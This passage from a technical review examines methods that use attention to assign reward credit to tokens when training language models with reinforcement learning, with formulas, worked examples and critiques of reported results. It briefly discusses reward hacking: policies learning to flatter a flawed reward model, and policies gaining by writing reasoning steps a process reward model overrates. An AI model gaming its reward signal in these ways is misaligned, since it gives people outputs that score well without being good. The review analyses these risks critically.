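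The same conclusion follows more simply, without a potential. The weights sum to 1, so without discounting, the token rewards sum to $\beta r + (1-\beta)r = r$. Each response keeps its total reward, so the policy with the highest expected total stays the same. This holds even at $\beta = 1$, a case that Chan and colleagues thought their result did not cover. It also holds for equal or random weights, so it gives no reason to believe that attention assigns the reward to the right tokens.

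PPO can still miss the best response even though the total reward is unchanged. When it updates a token, it ignores rewards assigned to earlier tokens, on the assumption that the token cannot affect them. Here it can, because every share depends on the finished text. Suppose the last token could be either of two words. The first would give the response a reward of 2.0 and receive a weight of 0.1, and the second would give it a reward of 1.0 and receive a weight of 0.5. At $\beta = 1$ the last token receives 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the update favours the worse response. At $\beta = 0.5$ it receives 1.1 and 0.75, so the update favours the better one.

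The simple argument fails under discounting, because the timing of each share then matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first token undiscounted, the five-token response from before has a discounted return of 1.65. A response with a lower reward of 1.9, but with weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, has a discounted return of 1.73. Training would favor this second response only because the reward model puts most of its attention on the first token. Chan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 in all their experiments.

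Training with a reward model also normally includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. With a penalty of strength $\kappa$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\kappa}\right)$$

for prompt $x$, response $y$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Redistribution with $\beta$ leaves $r$ alone, so this optimum does not move. Chan and colleagues also describe a version that adds the shares to the ordinary reward, which doubles every total. Without a penalty, doubling changes nothing. With $\kappa = 1$, a response that scores one point more than an equally likely rival should become 2.7 times as probable as the rival, but doubling the reward raises this to 7.4 times. The experiments avoid the problem by keeping the total fixed and using the same drift target for every method.

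Attention Based Credit may speed up or steady training, but because it keeps the total reward fixed, it doesn't change which complete responses score highest. If the reward model gives high scores to flattery, the policy may learn to flatter sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that more effective optimization could worsen overfitting to the reward model's mistakes. They saw no more of it than in ordinary training, but they didn't explore the question fully.

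### The experiments of 2024

Chan and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. In the second, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J summarized Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single requests, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. They compared three ways of paying the same total reward and reported the average over the whole of training, with 95% confidence intervals:

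| Task | All at the end | Equal shares | Attention Based Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

An average over training favours a method that learns quickly, even if it doesn't end up higher. The evidence for attention is clearest on the film reviews, where the method needed fewer than half the steps to reach the best level of ordinary training, and equal shares did worse than both. In the sweep over $\beta$ on the same task, reward rose steadily towards $\beta = 1$, so it apparently did little harm there that PPO does not take earlier rewards into account.

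The advantage on summaries is smaller than the uncertainty. On dialogue, the method gained 0.77 over giving the whole reward at the end, but dividing the reward equally among tokens gained 0.66 by itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from spreading the reward out, and the remaining 0.11 came from using attention to set the shares.

Results on longer responses support the same conclusion. When Chan and colleagues required the film reviews to be 140–160 tokens long, ordinary training often collapsed after finding a good policy, while all the methods that spread the reward, including equal shares, stayed stable. They had not searched extensively for better training settings, so some of these collapses may have been avoidable.

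Chan and colleagues also evaluated the dialogue models with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares pairs of answers. It chose the answer from the model trained with Attention Based Credit over the one from the model trained with the reward at the end about 69% of the time. This is better evidence of quality than the reward itself, but it doesn't show that attention was responsible, because there was no similar comparison with a model trained by dividing the reward equally among tokens. They ran everything on a single graphics card and present the dialogue task as a proof of concept.

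### Alternatives that can assign blame

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share of the reward has the same sign as the total. If a good answer contains one false sentence and the reward model attends to it heavily, that sentence receives a large reward. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *SCAR* and add that the last layer's attention does not capture what the reward model computed in earlier layers.

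They propose Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. Each piece of text receives the average change in score it causes when it is added to the response, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose the reward model gives "good" a score of 2, "not" a score of 0 and "not good" a score of −1. The word "good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so it receives 0.5. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so it receives −1.5. The two values sum to −1, the score of the full text. Attention would have penalized both words.

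The number of combinations doubles with every extra piece, so Cao and colleagues group tokens into phrases or sentences and approximate the values. They report that their method learns faster and reaches higher final rewards than attention-based division on sentiment control, summarization and instruction following.

A cheaper alternative is to read the reward model's score after every token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's existing output layer to all the hidden states of a response, and pay each token the change in score since the previous one:

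$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$. Suppose the score is 0.5 for the prompt alone and then 0.7, 1.6, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.0 after each of five tokens. The token rewards are 0.2, 0.9, −0.1, 0.6 and −0.1. They sum to 1.5, which is the final score minus the prompt's score. Since the prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, subtracting it does not change which response is best. (Zhang describes RED as fitting a linear probe to the hidden states, but the method as published trains nothing.)

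In RED, the potential is the score of the text so far, so the shaping theorem applies and no token can alter the rewards of earlier ones. Li and colleagues also show that, with an exact critic, the shaping would not change any advantage, because it lowers the value of every possible next token and the expected value by the same amount. Any benefit must therefore come from making the critic easier to learn or its errors less harmful. RED's weakness is that the reward model learned to score finished responses, so its score halfway through a sentence may mean little. Cao and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they score a response with some of its pieces blanked out.

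Li and colleagues compared RED with Attention Based Credit, using PPO for both. On a question-answering dataset, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model earned an average reward of 1.46 with ordinary PPO, −0.43 with Attention Based Credit and 3.48 with RED. The newer 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 scored 2.51 before reinforcement learning, then 3.97, 2.48 and 5.63 with the same three methods. Attention Based Credit also earned less reward than PPO on summaries, but the gap was smaller. The results were more mixed with GPT-4 as the judge. When it compared the older model's summaries with those of the starting model, the win rate was 56.5% for PPO, 60.5% for Attention Based Credit and 65.5% for RED.

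Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights failed to reflect how the reward model arrived at its score. That is plausible because attention tracks other measures of importance only loosely, but they did not test it. Their runs of the method are also a competitor's, and they used different models and mostly different data from the original experiments. At the least, the original gains don't carry over to every setting.

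In another test, they added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the natural variation among them, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Training with these noisy rewards still beat PPO with the whole reward at the end of the response. As with equal shares in the dialogue task, much of the benefit seems not to depend on crediting exactly the right tokens.

### Training the reward model's attention

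All these methods take the reward model's total score as given. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often neglect the conversation a response is meant to answer. They trained a reward model on a standard human preference dataset, then deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning. With 90% of it deleted, the model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell only from 72.0% to 68.5%. In one example, they changed the conversation so that a good response no longer suited it, and its score rose from 2.87 to 2.95.

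Their attention measurements are also relevant to Attention Based Credit. In layers 25 to 28 of this 8-billion-parameter model, about 60% of the attention went to two markers, one at the start of the text and one at the end of the conversation. The conversation got about 20% and the response another 20%. If the last layers of Chan and colleagues' reward models distributed attention similarly, rescaling the weights over the response discarded about four fifths of the attention before the method divided the reward among tokens.

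Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, changes how the reward model learns. A language model first marks the parts of the conversation that are relevant to judging the response. The training objective then rewards a high average attention score on the marked tokens:

$$Z = \frac{1}{|c|\,L}\sum_{i\in c}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{q^{l}\cdot k_i^{l}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $c$ is the set of marked tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, $q^l$ is the last token's query in layer $l$ and $k_i^l$ is the key of token $i$. A further term penalizes uneven scores, since the model could otherwise raise the average by attending to a few tokens. Because $Z$ uses the scores before the softmax, raising all scores equally would increase it without moving any attention. Dou and colleagues report that attention to the conversation did rise.

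They then trained policies with the new reward model and with an ordinary one, and compared the responses. AttnRM's policy won 62% of the comparisons on summaries and lost 29%. It won 36% and lost 20% on questions that test harmlessness, and the rest were ties. The reward model's average accuracy on four unfamiliar sets of preferences rose from 58.8% to 60.7%, a small gain from a low level.

Unlike Attention Based Credit, AttnRM can change which behaviour training rewards, because it changes the score itself. A reward model that ignores the question will reward answers to the wrong question however carefully a method divides the reward. More attention to the question does not guarantee better judgement, but the policy comparisons suggest that it helped here. (Another way to influence what a reward model scores is to build it on interpretable features.)

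### What verifiable rewards changed

Attention Based Credit and RED both require a reward model, but much reasoning training soon stopped using one. Zhang recounts how DeepSeek's R1 showed that GRPO could produce long chains of thought with rewards for correct answers alone. The automatic check that replaces the reward model has no attention weights, and GRPO has no critic that denser rewards could help. Responses also became far longer, which made dividing credit more important. The policy's own attention could supply the weights instead. Chan and colleagues had tried this on film reviews, with results about equal to ordinary training.

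Reward models remain in use for open-ended tasks, and some reasoning methods combine one with a verifiable reward. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the second signal comes from a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. The method estimates how much that score would change if a padding token replaced a given token. Gradients supply this estimate for every token in a single backward pass. Each token then receives

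$$\tilde r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_i)$$

where $R_s$ is the step's score, $w_i$ is the token's share of the total estimated influence within the step, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The method adds this number to the token's GRPO advantage.

Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 48.0% with GRPO alone and 53.8% with the added reward. A small Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode, which started from a higher accuracy, gained 2.5 points. These comparisons do not isolate the value of dividing credit among tokens, because the process reward model also supplies new information. Nearly all of the added reward is the step's score, which every token in the step shares. In a step of 100 tokens with a score of 0.8, an average token receives 0.804, and a token with a fifth of all the influence receives 0.88.

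Like attention, the formula does not show whether a token raised or lowered the score. Wu and colleagues tried a version that kept the sign, but it worked less well, possibly because positive and negative influences within a step do not balance. Knowing which tokens lowered the score may therefore be less useful in practice than it seems.

Their method also adds token rewards to the total reward instead of dividing the total among tokens, so it loses the property that made Attention Based Credit safe. A well-rated step earns these rewards even in a rollout with a wrong answer, so the policy can gain by writing steps that the process reward model overrates.

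## Weighting tokens by the trained model's own attention

The policy's own attention maps show which earlier tokens it drew on while writing, but they don't measure the quality of the result. Methods based on these maps therefore still use the reward to determine the direction of each update.

The most developed of these methods comes from *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (October 2025; ICML 2026), by Li and colleagues, a different team from the one behind RED. They look for a pattern in a model's attention while it solves maths problems, then give extra credit to the tokens that fit the pattern.

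### Preplan and anchor tokens

Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, on school-level word problems. Their ranking of heads by how far back they attend uses this average:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{s\le t} A_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of response positions and $A_{t,s}$ is the head's attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$. The 30% of heads with the smallest $d$ are the local heads, and the 30% with the largest $d$ are the global heads. Averaging the attention maps within each group gives a local map, $\bar{A}^{\mathrm{loc}}$, and a global map, $\bar{A}^{\mathrm{glob}}$.

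In the local map, most tokens attend to their immediate neighbours, but every so often one looks further back. These breaks tend to come where a new phrase begins. In "by the way", the first word could have been many others and draws on earlier text, while "the" and "way" follow almost automatically. Li and colleagues measure the effect with the Windowed Average Attention Distance (WAAD):

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s\le t}\bar{A}^{\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

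The cap $W = 10$ stops a few distant tokens from dominating the sum. Suppose a token in the middle of a phrase puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token, 0.2 on the token three places back and 0.1 on one forty places back. The distance of forty is capped at 10, so the token's WAAD is 0.7 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.3. If the first token of the next phrase puts 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 of its attention on tokens one, five and forty places back, its WAAD is 6.3.

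The global map shows something else, a small number of tokens that many later positions attend to. Their score is the Future Attention Influence (FAI):

$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}(s)}\bar{A}^{\mathrm{glob}}_{t,s}$$

During training, $\mathcal{T}(s)$ contains the response positions 10 to 100 places after $s$. The gap excludes attention from the rest of the token's own phrase.

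A preplan token is one where WAAD peaks, and an anchor token is one with a high FAI. Li and colleagues interpret the two as a recurring pattern in which the model attends back to the problem to determine how the next step begins, then, at the same position or soon after, generates a token that later tokens keep attending to. Anchors often carry definitions or intermediate results.

On 70 problems, the model was less certain at preplan tokens than average. The entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible, averaged 0.36 at preplan tokens and 0.24 over all tokens. About 53% of anchors coincided with a preplan token or came right after one, compared with 37% when the positions were random.

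### The replacement test

To test whether anchors matter, Li and colleagues forced the model to write each of its most probable candidate tokens in turn at a chosen position, and let it finish by always taking the most probable next token. They compared each new continuation with the original by Jaccard overlap, the number of content words the two share divided by the number that appear in either.

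The average overlap was 0.534 after a change at a high-FAI position and 0.631 after a change at a low-FAI position. Two continuations with 40 distinct content words each would share about 28 words after the high-FAI change and 31 after the low-FAI change. The difference is modest but fairly consistent, since the high-FAI change had the larger effect in 87% of trials.

In one of their examples, the question is how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days. The response begins "To determine how much", and "much" has a high FAI. When they replaced "much" with "many", the model worked through packs of four yogurts rather than the price of one, and reached the same answer of 75 dollars. When they replaced it with "long", the model answered a different question. Changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days", at a low-FAI position, left the rest of the response unchanged.

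The example also suggests a simpler explanation. "How long" and "how much" begin different questions, so anyone could predict from the words alone that the continuation would change. The test would have to compare high- and low-FAI tokens of the same kind and similar entropy to show that attention identifies influential tokens better than their meaning or the model's uncertainty does. Overlap in wording is also a weak measure of influence on the answer, as the packs of four show.

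### Three credit schemes

All three schemes multiply the ordinary GRPO advantage of certain tokens by up to 1.5. Local-chunk credit selects the 40% of tokens whose WAAD changes most at the next token, which picks out the ends of preplan peaks. Global-anchor credit selects the 40% with the highest FAI.

Coupled rhythm credit starts from the anchors and asks whether the model had any real choice there. If an anchor's own WAAD is low and a sharp change in WAAD occurred up to three tokens earlier, the phrase had probably already settled what the anchor would be. Li and colleagues call such an anchor locally dominated and move a share $\alpha$ of its bonus back to the preplan token that introduced it:

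$$\gamma_t = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{for an ordinary anchor}\\ 1 + 0.5\,(1-\alpha) & \text{for a locally dominated anchor}\\ 1 + 0.5\,\alpha & \text{for its preplan token}\\ 1 & \text{for any other token}\end{cases}$$

With half of the bonus moved back, the anchor and its preplan token each get a weight of 1.25. In a rollout with an advantage of +1, both receive +1.25. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, both receive −1.25, while an ordinary anchor receives −1.5. (A token that qualifies in two roles collects both bonuses.)

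A token becomes an anchor only if later tokens attend to it, so its weight depends on how the response continues. This can bias the update. Suppose a promising response could continue with either of two equally likely tokens, and both lead to an average advantage of +0.5. Ordinary GRPO would, on average, leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the first token always becomes an anchor and the second never does, the weighted averages are +0.75 and +0.5, and training makes the first more probable although it is no better. In an unpromising response the bias is reversed, so much of it may cancel out. Li and colleagues detach the weights, which stops gradients from flowing through the attention maps, but the bias remains because it comes from the sampled tokens.

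### What the training runs found

Selecting 40% of the tokens and multiplying their advantage by 1.5 also makes the average update 20% stronger. A gain over GRPO could therefore come from the extra strength and not from the choice of tokens. Li and colleagues included two useful controls, which amplify random tokens or the tokens with the highest entropy:

| Tokens amplified | Countdown | Mixed questions | Maths (8B) | Logic puzzles |
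|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 89.3 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 90.3 |
| Local-chunk | 59.9 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 91.4 |
| Global-anchor | 60.4 | 49.6 | 42.1 | 93.2 |
| Coupled | 63.1 | 50.1 | 43.2 | 93.5 |

The figures are percentages. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. The maths column averages five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The other columns are for 4-billion-parameter models.

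On the logic puzzles, amplifying random tokens produced 5.4 of the 9.6 points gained over GRPO, so more than half of that improvement did not depend on attention. In mathematics, amplifying random tokens added only 0.2 points, while the coupled scheme added 3.8. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the coupled scheme raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 44.8% to 47.3%, but local-chunk credit alone reached 47.2%. Moving credit between anchors and preplan tokens therefore added only 0.1 points in that setting.

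Perhaps the best evidence that the ranking contains information is that reversing it hurt performance. When Li and colleagues amplified the bottom 40% of tokens instead of the top 40%, the maths average for Qwen3-8B fell to 32.5%, well below GRPO's. Both runs amplified the same number of tokens by the same amount, so the 10.7-point difference between them must come from which tokens were amplified or from noise between runs, and noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

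Smaller differences are harder to judge because Li and colleagues report one score per setting, without error bars or repeated runs from different random seeds. Their controls give a rough idea of the noise. GRPO, random amplification and a run that treated every token as an anchor scored 39.4, 39.6 and 39.8, and attention should have made little difference in any of them. Compared with that 0.4-point spread, a gain of 3.8 points looks meaningful.

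In another sweep, the coupled scheme scored 43.2% when it selected 40% of tokens, but 40.6% with 20%, 40.2% with 60% and 40.7% with 80%. The method may work well only in a narrow range, or the scores may be noisy and the 43.2% partly luck. The cap on WAAD and the range for FAI were also the best values tried, apparently on the same benchmarks as the main results, and picking the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is.

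The way the scores were smoothed adds to the problem. Li and colleagues plot a running average of peak performance:

$$m_t = a\,\max(x_t,\,m_{t-1}) + (1-a)\,m_{t-1}$$

where $x_t$ is the latest test score, $m_t$ is the plotted value and $a$ sets the amount of smoothing. The plotted value can never fall. With $a = 0.5$, a model that scores 40, 44, 38 and 43 in successive tests ends at 42.5, although its average is 41.25. A model that scores 41.25 every time ends at 41.25. The measure favours runs that fluctuate and hides any late collapse.

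The tables seem to contain these smoothed values as well. MATH500, one of the five maths benchmarks, has 500 problems, so accuracy in a single evaluation must be a multiple of 0.2%. Li and colleagues report 77.1% for GRPO and 79.7% for the coupled scheme, neither of which is a multiple of 0.2%. Smoothing applies equally to every method and probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the scores are not simply the final model's accuracy.

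Countdown has 512 test puzzles, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of puzzles alone. The 10.5-point lead over GRPO is far larger than that, but the 5.4-point lead over high-entropy tokens could more easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also ran the coupled scheme on other models. It raised the average from 20.5% to 26.3% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 47.3% to 49.3% for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. For a 3-billion-parameter base Llama model, they report a relative improvement of 18.8%, from 4.8% to 5.7%.

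The coupled scheme's advantage over GRPO, which does not use attention to weight tokens, depended on the choice of heads and layers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 37.1% on maths and the coupled scheme 39.2%. The scheme did worse than GRPO when it averaged over all heads instead of the local and global ones (36.5%) or read layers from the whole network instead of the middle third (35.1%).

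*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) objects more generally that methods of this kind estimate a token's importance entirely from heuristics inside the model. Li and colleagues accept a version of this objection, saying that their method doesn't assess whether each step is correct or treat attention maps as unbiased explanations. A lucky guess gets the bonus if it leads to a correct answer and later tokens attend to it.

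### Tracing attention to the answer

FAI counts attention from later tokens whether or not those tokens contribute to the answer, so a false start that the model develops at length and then abandons can have a high FAI. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, try to exclude such dead ends with a method called FlowTracer. Several of them also worked on the preplan-and-anchor paper.

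FlowTracer treats each token as a node in a network, with a link from every token to every later one. The link from token $i$ to token $k$ has the strength $W_{ik}$, which is the attention that $k$ pays to $i$, averaged over the heads in the middle third of the layers. Working backwards from the answer, the method computes how much of each token's influence gets there:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

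where $h$ is 1 for the answer itself. It then rescales each link and sends one unit of flow forward from the question:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}, \qquad f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\,W'_{ik}$$

The rescaled links out of each token sum to 1, so no flow disappears on the way, and a link into a dead end carries almost nothing. (The construction resembles the Doob h-transform, which conditions a random process on where it ends.)

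Take a question token, three reasoning tokens A, B and C, and an answer token, with these attention weights:

| Attending token | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | | | |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | |
| Answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B receives an average of 0.5 from the tokens after it, nearly twice as much as A's 0.27. But most of B's attention comes from C, which receives little attention from the answer. Working backwards gives $h$ values of 0.1 for C, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 for B, and 0.2 × 0.19 + 0.6 ≈ 0.64 for A. In this small example with a single question token, the flow through each token equals its $h$, so A carries 0.64 of the flow and B only 0.19. FlowTracer therefore ranks A first, although B receives the most attention on average.

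The credit rule is simpler than the coupled scheme. It gives the 40% of tokens with the most flow a weight of 1.5 and the rest a weight of 1, and it doesn't share credit between an anchor and its preplan token. Dong and colleagues found that flow works only as a ranking. When they used it directly as the weight, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average fell to 28.7%, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 39.4% for the simple rule. This happened because a few tokens carry most of the flow, and their updates became far too strong.

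Their test measures influence by changes in the final answer, which is more informative than word overlap. On 500 school-level problems, they cut each response off at a random point, masked 20% of the tokens before the cut so that later tokens couldn't attend to them, and let the model continue. Masking high-flow tokens changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow ones. The answer switched between correct and incorrect in 14.9%, 4.5% and 0.5% of cases, respectively.

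In one example, the correct answer was 42 pages. When high-flow tokens were masked, the model repeated earlier calculations, lost track of how many pages remained and answered 120. When low-flow tokens were masked, it still reached 42, by slightly different steps. Because the experiment included a random control, it is good evidence that flow identifies tokens the model needs, though masking a fifth of the context is a drastic intervention.

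The training results are less distinctive. FlowTracer raised the maths average of Qwen3-8B from 39.4% to 43.4%. Dong and colleagues compare this with 41.3% for an attention baseline, whose scores match those of local-chunk credit. FlowTracer's advantage over the coupled scheme, which scored 43.2%, is only 0.2 points, and on Countdown it is 0.1. With longer responses, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 48.6% with FlowTracer and 47.3% with the coupled scheme, so following the flow to the answer may help more when responses are longer. Dong and colleagues use the same peak-tracking curves and also report single scores. Their GRPO figures are identical to the earlier ones, so they add no independent estimate of the baseline.

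High-flow tokens are often punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, while many nouns and verbs have low flow. In an ablation, Dong and colleagues gave credit only to high-flow delimiters, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 37.1% to 38.8%. Giving credit only to high-flow content words raised it to 37.6%, and using both raised it to 39.4%. Delimiters may well collect information about the sentence before them, as Dong and colleagues believe, but they are also typical attention sinks. Amplifying randomly chosen delimiters, without using attention maps, would show how much the flow calculation contributes beyond finding punctuation.

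FlowTracer needs an answer in a known place, such as a marked box at the end, so it doesn't transfer directly to open-ended writing. *AnchorCredit* (2026) deals with structured outputs whose parts are each checked separately. It uses the policy's attention to estimate which sentences of the reasoning belong to each part, and assigns that part's credit to those sentences.

### Separating necessary from redundant steps

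A model can also keep reasoning after it has solved a problem. Developers often discourage this with a length penalty, which reduces the reward for a correct answer as the response gets longer. But the penalty applies to the whole response, including the steps that found the answer. ATTNPO (Nie et al., ACL 2026) uses attention to direct the penalty at the redundant steps.

Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a short final solution. While writing the solution, the model has to pick out the steps the solution depends on. Nie and colleagues therefore scored each step by the attention it receives from the solution, divided by the number of tokens in the step. They looked for attention heads whose scores separate necessary steps from redundant ones.

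To find these heads, the researchers took 300 easy questions, chose one correct response to each, and had three other language models label every step as essential or redundant. They kept only the labels all three agreed on. For each head, they counted how often an essential step scored higher than a redundant one from the same response. The best head scored the essential step higher in 95% of pairs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and in 96% in one with 7 billion.

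These heads match the judgement of other language models on easy questions, but that doesn't quite show that they identify what the policy needed. A rule that simply preferred earlier steps would be a useful comparison, because it might also do well, given that a recheck usually follows the work it checks. Nie and colleagues also tested the best head on hard competition problems. They removed either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest, then had the model write its solution from the remaining steps. The model solved fewer problems without the high-scoring steps, while removing the low-scoring ones made little difference.

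Training starts from the advantage that the length penalty produces. If all rollouts for a prompt are correct, the shorter ones have positive advantages and the longer ones negative. ATTNPO averages the step scores of three selected heads and compares them with a threshold:

$$S_{\text{base}} = p^{2}\,\frac{|F|}{|o|}$$

where $|F|$ is the length of the final solution, $|o|$ is the length of the whole response and $p$ is the share of rollouts that were correct. The ratio is roughly what each token would receive if the solution spread its attention evenly. The factor $p^2$ lowers the threshold on hard problems, where a step that looks redundant may be useful exploration.

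Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens, including a solution of 200, and 80% of the rollouts are correct. The threshold is 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064. If the response has a positive advantage, steps above the threshold keep all of it. A step with a score of 0.032, half the threshold, keeps only 0.64 × 0.5 = 32% in the smaller model. If the response is correct but has a negative advantage because it is long, steps above the threshold get no penalty at all, and the others get the full penalty. Incorrect responses keep the same advantage for every token. (The reduction for positive advantages starts partway through training. Nie and colleagues say it starts later on harder problems, but their printed formula delays it on easier ones, presumably by mistake.)

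These are the averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Starting model | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| 1.5B | Length penalty alone | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| 1.5B | ATTNPO | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| 7B | Starting model | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| 7B | Length penalty alone | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| 7B | ATTNPO | 73.1% | 2,922 |

The length penalty alone, which Nie and colleagues ran under the same conditions, is a fairer baseline than the starting model they emphasize. Compared with the penalty alone, adding attention made responses 23% shorter in the smaller model and 31% shorter in the larger one, while accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.6 points. The accuracy gain over the starting model therefore comes from reinforcement learning with the ordinary penalty.

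The method also shortened responses on tasks outside its mathematical training data. Compared with using the length penalty alone, the smaller model was more accurate on programming problems (30.4% versus 28.6%) but less accurate on graduate-level science questions (36.4% versus 39.2%). The larger model was slightly less accurate on both.

### Whether the trained models became easier to understand

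In a summary for lay readers, Li and colleagues present their work as a step towards finding out whether understanding how models reason can help make them reason better. Their results give some support to the idea that it can. They also hope for "more transparent" optimization, and Dong and colleagues write of more interpretable training. Researchers can see which tokens received a larger update, which makes the training process transparent in one respect, but the resulting model may be no easier to understand.

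None of the three papers tests whether training makes a model's attention a better guide to its reasoning. Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues measure accuracy after training, and Nie and colleagues measure accuracy and length. A direct test would train one model with ordinary GRPO and another with coupled credit, then repeat the replacement test on both. If changing an anchor predicted a change of answer more reliably in the second model, its attention would be the better guide. Another test would have people predict a model's answer from its highlighted tokens.

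Nie and colleagues came closest to such a test when they checked whether the selected heads keep their role. They ranked the heads again after 500 and 1,000 training steps, and the heads' accuracies correlated with the original ones at more than 0.85. This is encouraging for the method, but those runs used only the length penalty, without the attention-based weights, so they provide little evidence about what happens to the heads once the update depends on them.

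Better scores after training also don't confirm the interpretation behind a method. If the preplan-and-anchor rhythm explained the gains, the layers where it is clearest should give the best training signal. In the last third of the 4-billion-parameter model's layers, 57% of anchors coincided with or followed a preplan token, compared with 36% by chance. In the middle third the figures were 52% and 41%, the weakest association of the three. Yet training with the middle layers produced a score of 39.2%, while training with the last third produced 36.4%, which was below GRPO's score. Some property of the tokens chosen from the middle layers seems to help, but it may not be the rhythm.

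During ATTNPO training, phrases such as "Wait", which introduce a doubt or a recheck, became much rarer on competition problems. A shorter chain of thought takes less time to read, and it loses nothing important if the missing steps were redundant. But these phrases can show a reader where the model was unsure, and Nie and colleagues did not test whether the shorter text reveals the model's mistakes as well as the longer text does.

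## Using attention to choose what a model trains on

A training method can also use attention earlier, to select the text that the model learns from before any credit is assigned. Attention is an unreliable signal, but this use of it is fairly safe when the reward is verifiable. If the method relies on attention to decide where to collect more rollouts and chooses a poor place, the answer check still scores those rollouts correctly, and the main harm is wasted computation. Using attention to give tokens extra credit is riskier because choosing the wrong token makes the update itself wrong.

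### Branching where later steps attend

Liu and colleagues developed AttnRL from TreeRL, an earlier method that estimates how promising a partial response is by finishing it several times. If most of the endings reach the right answer, the partial response is probably sound. TreeRL samples six responses to a prompt, finds the two tokens in each where the next-token probabilities had the highest entropy, and generates two new endings from each of these points. That adds 24 responses to the original six.

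High entropy shows where the model could easily have written something else, but the alternatives may be mere rewordings. AttnRL branches at steps that later steps attend to. It splits a response into steps at blank lines, runs the response through the model once more to get the attention maps, and combines the token weights into a weight $\alpha^{l,h}_{j,k}$, the attention that step $j$ pays to step $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The Forward Context Influence (FCI) of step $k$ is then

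$$y_k = \max_{l,h}\ \sum_{j\ge k+4}\alpha^{l,h}_{j,k}$$

The sum skips the steps right after $k$, using the same gap of four that Bogdan and colleagues used to find receiver heads. The maximum keeps only the head that gives step $k$ the most attention. If three later steps give step $k$ weights of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 in one head and 0.01 each in every other head, its FCI is 0.06.

Li and colleagues' anchor score averages over later positions and selected heads, whereas this score sums over later steps and takes the maximum over all heads, so the two can rank steps differently. The sum favours early steps because more steps come after them. In a 40-step response, step 2 receives attention from 35 later steps and step 35 from only two. With the maximum, a single head attending to a sink can give a step a high score.

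In one example, the model counts the three-digit numbers divisible by both 11 and 5. The high-scoring steps include "Alright, so the next step is", where the model starts on its plan, but also "Wait, let me verify that" and a later "Alternatively". The last two come after the model has found the right answer, 17, and both confirm it, so branching there would probably produce more copies of the same answer. AttnRL partly avoids this because it takes the 20% of steps with the highest FCI and branches at the two earliest. Liu and colleagues chose this rule because a misleading early step can send the whole response in the wrong direction.

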